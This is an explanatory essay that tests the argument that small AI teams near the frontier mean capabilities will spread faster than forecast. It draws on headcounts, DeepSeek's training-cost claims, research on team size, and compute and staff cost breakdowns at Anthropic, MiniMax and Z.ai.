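# Does small-team efficiency mean that frontier AI capabilities will spread faster than forecast?

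## What is the argument that small teams mean fast diffusion?

The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached so far. A few large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have set it for most of the past few years, but much smaller companies have built models that come close. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew wide attention to this in January 2025 with its R1 model. Many observers concluded that if a few hundred people can nearly match the leaders, AI capabilities will spread fast and no developer will stay ahead for long. That would undermine any safety plan that relies on a careful developer using its lead to test its models and fix their faults.

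A *follower* is a developer that builds a capability after another developer has shown it to be possible. The *lag* is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and a follower's first model to reach it. The *lead* is the same interval from the leader's perspective, the time it has before the next developer catches up. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others able to build or run it.

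### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. These are arranged in layers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training software sets the weights by showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Compute* is the computing work that goes into developing or running AI, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money.

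The work starts with experiments, because researchers have far more ideas about network design, data and training settings than they can use, and they can rarely judge an idea without testing it. They train small models to see which ideas help, then larger ones to see whether they still help at scale. Meanwhile, other staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and generate artificial data where real data runs short.

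The next stage is pre-training, in which a large network learns from that data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

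Reinforcement learning turns the base model into something people want to use. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Some rewards are based on human ratings and others on automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

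Last, the developer tests the model, adds filters and tools, and decides who may use it. It can keep the model in-house, sell access, or publish the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that most such models are not fully open source, because their developers hold back the training code and data.

The *final training run* is the training that produces the released model. *Research compute* is all the compute a company spends on developing models, including experiments, data generation, abandoned runs and final training runs. When people say what a model "cost to train", they usually mean the final run alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain why the distinction matters for diffusion: if most of the money goes on finding out what works,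 a competitor who learns this from the leader could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

### What the makers must have

An AI developer needs researchers, chips, data and know-how. Chips are the most visible expense. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on AI development. Know-how is harder to price. Much of it is knowing which ideas failed, and it spreads through publications, gossip and people changing jobs.

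These inputs depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that compute is useful only if researchers have worthwhile experiments to run on it. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At very high values, they are nearly interchangeable.

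A formula that Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a feel for the middle of the range:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The elasticity in this formula is exactly one. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute could keep pace, but only with about six and a half times as much research labour. With an elasticity below one, compute becomes harder to replace with labour as the shortage grows, until no number of researchers is enough.

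Better methods ease the shortage for everyone who has them. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability obtained per unit of training compute, and it rises as methods and data improve. Researchers often express the gain as "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, a company that adopts it can act as though it had three times as many chips. This is a simplification, because some methods save more at large scale than at small scale.

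A follower can also learn from the leader's product through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The term originally meant copying the stronger model's probabilities for every possible output, but people now also use it for training on the finished text, which requires only access to the model.

Judging when a follower has caught up also requires a common scale. Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being useful once the best models all score near the top. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or *ECI*, is a single capability score that Epoch AI currently computes from 41 benchmarks. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) can work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty and place all the models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, as with temperature.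 *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If a leader's model first scores 150 in March and a follower's first does so in August, the lag at that level is five months.

### The argument, step by step

1. Small teams have built models near the frontier.
2. So building such a model takes few people.
3. So the barrier to entry is low.
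4. So many developers will follow soon after each advance.
5. So leads will be shorter than forecasts assume.
6. So plans that need a long lead will fail.

The argument is appealing and has a believable mechanism. Once one company has shown that something can be done, others stop wondering whether it is possible and put their effort into doing it. They can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff and study its product. But each step in the argument leaves a gap in the reasoning, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step.

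A company's small headcount doesn't show that few people were needed to build its model, because it leaves out the academics whose papers the company used, the developers of its free software, and perhaps the staff of the leading company whose model wrote some of its training data. Success stories are also a skewed sample, because the news covers small teams that come close to the leader but not those that get nowhere. The few hundred people on a successful team may also be very unusual, and if only a handful of such groups exist, their success is no sign that many developers could do the same.

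A small team does not necessarily mean a low barrier to entry, because few people may still need much compute. A company might even be small because it spends on chips what another would spend on salaries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the strong claim that talent, data and algorithms are all irrelevant if compute is insufficient. Anthropic has a stake in that view because it campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But even if that view is wrong, headcount measures only one input, and the barrier depends on whichever input is hardest to get. The more easily good researchers can replace compute (that is, the higher the elasticity of substitution between them), the more we can infer about the barrier from a small, talented team.

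**From a low barrier to many quick followers.** If a follower reaches last year's frontier at a tenth of the price, that shows copying is cheap, but it is little evidence of what advancing the frontier would cost. Distillation is the clearest example because it needs a stronger model to learn from and so, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot directly push the frontier forward. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

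None of this refutes the argument, which depends only on other companies being able to follow the leader, but it does limit how quickly they can do so. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new methods would have to run its own training, for perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing. The leader can also slow followers somewhat by keeping its strongest model away from companies that might copy it.

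**From many followers to shorter leads than forecast.** Having more followers doesn't necessarily shorten a lead, because a lead ends when the first follower catches up. Twenty companies could reach a level two years after the leader without shortening its lead at all. The first to catch up may well be another giant with a similar budget, in which case small-team efficiency plays no part. Leaders also use efficient methods themselves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that falling costs let more developers reach any given level while also raising the level that the biggest spenders can reach.

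People often skip the comparison with forecasts, which may already account for small-team efficiency. Forecasters who extend past lags into the future, or who assume that the cost of a given capability will keep falling at its usual rate, have already counted the cheap, quick followers in the record. If someone then predicts faster diffusion than such a forecast because small teams are efficient, they count that efficiency twice. The argument holds only if followers are more efficient than the forecaster assumed, and we can check that only against a forecast that gives a date or a number.

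Whether a short lead would make a plan fail depends on how long a lead the plan needs and over whom. In its paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies over Chinese developers. A developer that only wants eight weeks of extra testing before each release needs much less, so a six-month lead would be too short for Anthropic's goal but long enough for the extra testing. A company may also be far ahead of foreign rivals but only just ahead of a domestic one. Some plans, such as chip export controls and measures against distillation, are attempts to lengthen the lead, so a short lead today might be as much a reason to adopt them as to drop them.

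The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it is bad. Leads might be short because several rich companies are at similar levels, or because secrets leak. In that case, a plan that needs a long lead is unlikely to work, whatever the size of the teams.

### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

People who argue about diffusion are often talking about different events.

Sometimes they mean that another developer can train such a model. According to Epoch AI, several other developers trained their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model. In this case, the skill of training these models has spread, and a developer that has it can go on to build the next model. The small-teams argument is about this kind of diffusion.

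People who say that frontier AI capabilities are spreading sometimes mean that anyone can download a capable model. In July 2026 the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). People who download such a model need hardware to run it, but they don't need to know how to train one. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

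And sometimes they mean that anyone can buy access. Anthropic sells the use of its general-access Claude models over the internet but keeps the weights, so it can change the terms on which customers get the capability. It can also decline to sell a model widely, as it did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

Access to a frontier model and the ability to build one can spread independently. If a leader published its weights on the day it finished training, the whole world could run the model before any other developer had learned to make one. Ten developers could also reach the same level and all keep their models private. This complicates the most widely quoted measurements, which compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the lag since October 2025 that range from about three to seven months, depending on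 the date and the skill tested. The lag depends on both what followers can build and what they are willing to release. Alibaba, for instance, publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. If other followers did the same, the measured lag would grow even if they were no worse at catching up.

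## How small are the teams near the frontier, and are small teams better at research?

Most examples of small teams near the frontier come from four Chinese companies. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, makes the V3 and R1 models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and MiniMax makes models under its own name. All four have far fewer staff than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but the available staff figures vary a lot in quality and rarely measure the same thing.

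### Headcounts

The most reliable headcounts are for Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to describe their workforces to investors before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot's headcount comes only from press reports. DeepSeek doesn't publish one. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a blog post from the weeks after R1 came out, repeats reports of 100 to 150 engineers. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, counted the people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. OpenAI's figure comes from a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarises. Anthropic's comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an anonymous news digest, so that figure is only a rough guide.

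| Developer | Date | All staff | Research and technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | – | 100–150 engineers |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | – | 356 authors across seven papers |
| Moonshot AI | early 2026 | about 300 | – |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | about 280 |
| Z.ai | June 2025 | about 880 | about 650 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | – |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | roughly 5,000 | – |
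| Google DeepMind | July 2025 | several thousand | over 3,000 authors of the Gemini 2.5 report |

Author counts only roughly measure research staff. DeepSeek's total includes people who have since left, and the V3 author list includes data annotators and business staff as well as researchers. Google is probably even more inclusive in whom it lists. Still, counting authors at least applies the same measure to both companies, and their counts differ by a factor of about nine. DeepSeek's stable core is much smaller than its total, since Johnston and Zegart found only 31 people who appear on all seven papers.

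Total headcount exaggerates the difference because the leaders are also large commercial businesses. OpenAI plans to grow to about 8,000 people by the end of 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* lists product development, sales and "technical ambassadorship" (helping business customers use the tools) among the planned hires, alongside research and engineering. The leaders also employ safety, policy and legal staff, and Google DeepMind has many scientists who work on biology or robotics. OpenAI has about twelve times as many staff as MiniMax, but if a third of OpenAI's staff did research (an illustrative guess), it would have only about five times as many researchers.

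The leaders were small until recently. According to 2023 figures in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, OpenAI had 375 staff in February of that year, a month before it released GPT-4, then the most capable model in the world. Anthropic started the year with 85. So a few hundred people could build the leading model in 2023, at least with Microsoft supplying the compute. That makes it less surprising that a few hundred people can come close to the frontier now, and suggests that much of the leaders' later hiring went into selling and running their models.

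The small companies don't seem to think that being small is an advantage worth keeping. In June 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the staff of every department (Liu 2026, *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). It had reportedly just raised about $7.5 billion.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. The claim that V3 cost under $6 million did more than anything else to persuade people that a small team could match the leaders cheaply.

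The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 designed for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster.

- Pre-training took 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 chip-hours.
- Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took 119,000.
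- Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, took 5,000.
- The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million.

The figure of 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training V3 is believable. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in that time, each chip would have to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas instead and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours.

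Most of the saving comes from V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it divides many of them into "experts" and sends each token to only a few, a method called mixture of experts. Some experts can become overloaded while others sit idle, along with the chips that hold them. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's software instead adjusts the experts' chances of selection after every training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underloaded ones, without changing how much weight a chosen expert's answer gets. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up less memory.

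Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips for similar or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is about eleven times as many hours as V3 took, but Llama also uses about eleven times as many parameters for every token (all 405 billion of them), and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. So the difference in hours is roughly what one would expect from the models' designs, and we can infer very little from it about the size of the teams. Large companies can also train models in relatively few hours. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours, fewer than V3, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

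The main omission from DeepSeek's cost total, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges, is the cost of earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a model to see whether it mattered. The total also omits salaries, data, and models that DeepSeek tried and abandoned. V3 learned some of its reasoning ability from an early version of R1, and the $10,000 counted for post-training is very unlikely to have covered the cost of creating that model.

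In January 2025, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund owned about $1.6 billion of servers. Only part of that should be counted toward V3, because the same machines served many models and the fund's trading. But it does mean that DeepSeek was a small team with a lot of money behind it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming bans on advanced chips instead. Reports that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s circulated widely, but Second Thoughts calls them unsubstantiated.

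The published training cost for R1 is also misleading. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put it at $294,000, or 147,000 H800 hours. That covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model, so a company starting from nothing would have to pay for V3 as well. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) makes the same objection to R1's low-cost reputation. According to Second Thoughts, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that developing R1 from V3 actually cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million. MiniMax's best-known cost figure, $0.53 million for its M1 model, also leaves out the base model, which the company already had. It covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips.

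A low cost is also less surprising given the general fall in costs. According to Bruegel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek cut training costs about eightfold but produced a model about half as good as the best, for a net gain of roughly fourfold. He thought this was about what the existing trend predicted. Amodei runs a competitor, and "half as good" is hard to define, but he is right to compare DeepSeek's gain with the trend.

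On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including all four in the table, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies believe this let DeepSeek understate its training cost (Osmonbekov, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026). They called the $5.6 million figure "misleading", saying it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek took (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

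This could mean two things. If the true cost is what DeepSeek would have paid at list price, the correction is small. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens for output from its main model in late 2024, so even ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000. If the true cost is what American companies spent developing the models that produced those tokens, the sum is enormous, but no company counts its suppliers' entire research budgets as its own costs. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no independent accounting.

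The dates also weaken the allegation about the original V3. The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024 and supplied training data for V3 and R1, but most of the American models on their list, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after both. Of the listed models, only the GPT-4 variants could have contributed to the first versions of V3 and R1. The allegation is more plausible for the updates that DeepSeek released under the same names later in 2025.

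Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This response doesn't address the $5.6 million. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek had acknowledged in its *Nature* paper that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said this was incidental.

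### The teams that didn't make it

To judge whether small teams are good at building frontier models, we'd need to know how many tried and failed, and the failures are harder to find than the successes.

In the November 2026 commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul says that dozens of Chinese companies are building competitive models, and names ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Many of these are huge companies rather than small teams. Gul sees their number as a strength for China, and it may be, but with so many attempts, a few surprising successes are to be expected even if most disappoint.

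A fairer test uses a list made before the results were known. In 2024 the Chinese press named six start-ups as the country's "AI tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The list didn't include DeepSeek. By the end of 2025, the first four companies on it were still developing large general models, while Baichuan had turned mainly to medicine and 01.AI had given up training the largest models. Four out of six is a good record, but these companies had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, so their record is weak evidence about small teams in general.

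There are failures outside China too. Inflection AI, an American company with about 70 employees and more than a billion dollars in funding, announced a model close to GPT-4 in March 2024. Within two weeks Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. Inflection showed that 70 people could get near the frontier, but also that doing so once doesn't bring in the money for the next model. Having a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a frontier model either. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the developers of Apertus-70B, a publicly funded Swiss model, used about 6 million chip-hours, more than twice V3's total, but the result was well short of the frontier. Apertus is not quite a failure, since its developers cared more about openness and lawful data than about topping benchmarks.

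Large teams also fall behind, and Meta is the standard example. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception, never released the largest version, and then spent billions of dollars hiring a new team. By February 2026 its best model was more than a year and a half behind the frontier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Second Thoughts quotes an anonymous poster, supposedly a Meta employee, who blamed bloat and said the group should have been small and focused on engineering, but too many people wanted to join. This may well be right, but it is one unverified complaint. Meta's team had also already grown large before its models fell behind. The first Llama paper had 14 authors and the Llama 3 paper had several hundred, yet Llama 3 was among the best open-weight models of its day.

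DeepSeek's staff seem to be unusual, which makes its success harder to copy. When Johnston and Zegart first studied DeepSeek's researchers in April 2025, the 31-person core had a median of about 700 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. The core's median has since risen to 1,200, partly because other researchers now cite DeepSeek's own papers so often.

Selection seriously weakens the claim that small teams are efficient, but it matters much less for the claim that capabilities will spread. Suppose 200 teams each have an independent 2% chance of reaching the frontier within a year. Any given team would very likely fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and one success is enough to end a lead. In practice the chances aren't independent, since all the teams could run short of chips at the same time, and far fewer than 200 can afford a serious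 attempt. Even so, a long list of failures wouldn't by itself show that a leader will keep its lead.

### What research on teams has found

The AI cases are so few and skewed that it makes sense to look for evidence in other fields. People who favour small teams often cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

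Wu, Wang and Evans measured disruption through citations. When a discovery replaces what came before, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. When it extends earlier work, they tend to cite both. For any given paper, let A be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite only its references. Then:

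disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with A = 60, B = 20 and C = 20 scores 0.4, which counts as very disruptive.

"Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" (2019) found that disruption falls steadily as teams grow. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, disruptiveness dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Larger teams produced more highly cited work, but they tended to build on recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older and more obscure ones. Part of the pattern might arise because different kinds of people choose small and large teams, but it also appeared when the same people moved between them.

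The measure has since drawn heavy criticism. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in 2024 that scores drift downwards as reference lists get longer, because a paper with more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. After they adjusted for this, the link between small teams and disruption was very weak, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. Other researchers found that papers with missing reference data can get the maximum score, because B and C are then zero. These problems make the original finding much less secure.

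*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. The paper also found declines in research on crop yields and medicine, and across the American economy research productivity halved about every 13 years.

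Part of this depends on measuring progress in percentages. If a field adds the same absolute amount every year, its growth rate falls even though each researcher contributes as much as ever. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity in the whole economy grows roughly this way. This objection doesn't apply to chips, where progress was exponential and took more and more people.

### Do these results apply to AI companies?

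Bloom and colleagues compare research at different dates, so their result doesn't show that small teams are better than large ones. They also count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. At an AI company, where much of the spending goes on compute, that method would count money spent on chips as additional researchers. The pattern of rising costs at the frontier might still apply to AI. If each advance takes more searching than the last, followers who can skip the search save more each time. The pattern could also help followers if the leaders' budgets stopped growing, because the leaders' progress would slow and they would be easier to catch.

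Wu, Wang and Evans compare teams of up to fifty people, so a team considered small in AI would be large in their data. Even DeepSeek reportedly has 100 to 150 engineers. Their small teams are closer in size to the eight-person Google team that in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That team worked inside one of the largest companies in the world, and a company with thousands of staff can contain hundreds of small teams. Citation data also leaves out the work AI companies keep secret, which probably includes much of their most valuable research.

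If the result did apply, it would count against the small-teams argument, because following an advance is much more like developing than disrupting. A follower takes a recent, popular idea and makes it work, perhaps more cheaply. In the 2019 data, large teams tended to do this kind of work. DeepSeek's record fits the description. V3 is still a transformer, and mixture of experts dates from 1991, as Bruegel points out. DeepSeek's contributions, such as the handicap for overloaded experts, made these methods more efficient. Amodei, quoted by Second Thoughts, said that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1.

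DeepSeek's work was still difficult and original. Even Amodei, who had reason to play it down, called V3's engineering innovations genuine and impressive. But they are evidence that a few hundred very good people with enough chips can improve on a known method. OpenAI in early 2023 is better evidence than DeepSeek on whether a group that size could find the next method first.

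## How do the costs of a frontier AI company divide between people and compute?

Small companies may have come close to the frontier by using talented people instead of chips. If so, we might expect them to spend a larger share of their money on people than the leaders do. Estimates of what individual models cost to develop give some idea of the usual split, and company accounts now allow a rough comparison between a leader and two followers.

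### The cost of developing one model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full development costs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

Chips are still useful after a training run, so the estimates include only the value that the hardware lost while developers were using it for the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. Their formula is roughly:

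hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for three months, and each chip is worth $15,000 including its share of the servers and networking. About $12 million of the chips' $150 million starting value counts as a cost of the model ($150 million × 0.25 years × 0.32). The multiplier is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the formula applies the rate at which chips initially lose value to the whole period.

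The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run cost only $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. Renting the hardware at public cloud prices would have about doubled the cost of the run, judging by the average for other models. A follower that can rent chips therefore needs far less money than one that has to buy them, provided that someone else has already built a large enough cluster and will rent it out.

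The $40 million covers only the final run. To include experiments and failed attempts, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute by an estimated factor of 1.2 to 4. They calculated the electricity bill from the chips' power use and energy prices at the time.

Staff costs were harder to estimate, because OpenAI and Google don't publish how much time each person spent on a model. Cottier and colleagues started with the number of contributors named in each model's paper. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on it, with a plausible range from 5% to 80%. They estimated that a full-time contributor typically cost $330,000 a year, including stock and overheads. GPT-4 had 284 named contributors, equivalent to about 57 full-time people costing $19 million a year. The estimates leave out data centre workers and other operations staff.

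| Share of development cost | Including stock | Excluding stock |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | about 20–33% |
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%. Cottier and colleagues thought the share was unusually high partly because Google makes its own chips and so gets them cheaply. Google also listed 941 contributors. The estimate assumes that 428 of them spent only about 1% of their time on the model, but it may still be too high. GPT-4's staff share was lower and close to GPT-3's. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284, so spending on people and on chips grew at roughly the same rate.

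These percentages depend heavily on the guess about working time. If staff made up 35% of a model's cost when contributors were assumed to spend 20% of their time on it, they would make up 52% if the assumption were 40%. Still, the estimates show that people were a substantial cost of the leading models of 2020 to 2023, even at companies with plenty of chips. Cottier and colleagues warned against assuming this would hold for later models.

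### The accounts of three companies

Company accounts cover everything a company spends, so we don't have to guess who worked on which model. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, with each item in millions of dollars and as a share of the company's total costs. Inference means running finished models, mostly for customers.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
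|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | unknown | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | unknown | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Staff and other combined | 2,900 (30%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing prospectuses. The Anthropic figures are much less certain. Epoch AI derived them from a December 2025 report in The Information, which gave Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for the year as $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, implying costs of $9.7 billion. The same report put training costs at $4.1 billion and the gross margin at 40%. Epoch AI took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, to be the cost of inference, which left $2.9 billion for all other costs.

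This last number is easy to misread as staff costs alone, because Epoch AI lists it in the row for staff. If Anthropic had spent all $2.9 billion on staff, its staff share would be 30%, compared with 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. For every dollar of staff costs, it would have spent $1.40 on research compute, compared with $3.00 at MiniMax and $2.50 at Z.ai. The companies with small teams would then rely more on compute than Anthropic, which would count against the idea that they replaced chips with talent.

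But the $2.9 billion also includes offices, marketing, legal fees and everything else that isn't compute. Epoch AI says it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs. If staff costs were about half of the $2.9 billion, Anthropic would have spent about as much on research compute for each dollar of staff costs as MiniMax and Z.ai did.

A fairer comparison combines staff with other costs at all three companies. On that measure, Anthropic spends the largest share of its costs on research and inference compute, at 70%, compared with 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. Much of the difference is due to inference, since Anthropic has far more paying customers. Without inference, research compute makes up 59% of Anthropic's remaining costs, 51% of MiniMax's and 60% of Z.ai's. Anthropic's share is between those of the two smaller companies, so there is no sign in these accounts that small companies divide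 their money differently.

OpenAI also seems to spend heavily on compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter post by capefearadvisors that draws on OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's compute spending, because it also buys compute from other companies, and some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

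### Anthropic's own figures

Better numbers for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 ahead of its planned stock market listing. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company had operating costs of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. These included $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Staff therefore made up less than 40% of costs other than compute, which confirms that treating all non-compute costs as staff costs is a serious mistake.

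The next table compares these figures with the earlier ones for MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute includes inference because Anthropic's figure does. The figures per employee are annualized and use the headcounts in the previous section, including roughly 5,000 for Anthropic in June 2026.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
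| Staff, share of costs | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| Compute, share of costs | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| Compute per dollar of staff costs | $2.80 | $3.80 | $2.70 |
| Staff cost per employee | about $1.26 million | about $166,000 | about $164,000 |
| Compute per employee | about $3.6 million | about $620,000 | about $440,000 |

Anthropic again falls between the two followers in both staff share and compute spending per dollar spent on staff. But the periods differ, and Anthropic's spending pattern changed a lot in the year between them. In the first half of 2025, it had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion, so its costs were $3.3 billion. Compute made up $2.33 billion of that, or 71%. A year later, it was spending nearly four times as much on compute, but compute's share had dropped to 53% because other costs had grown even faster.

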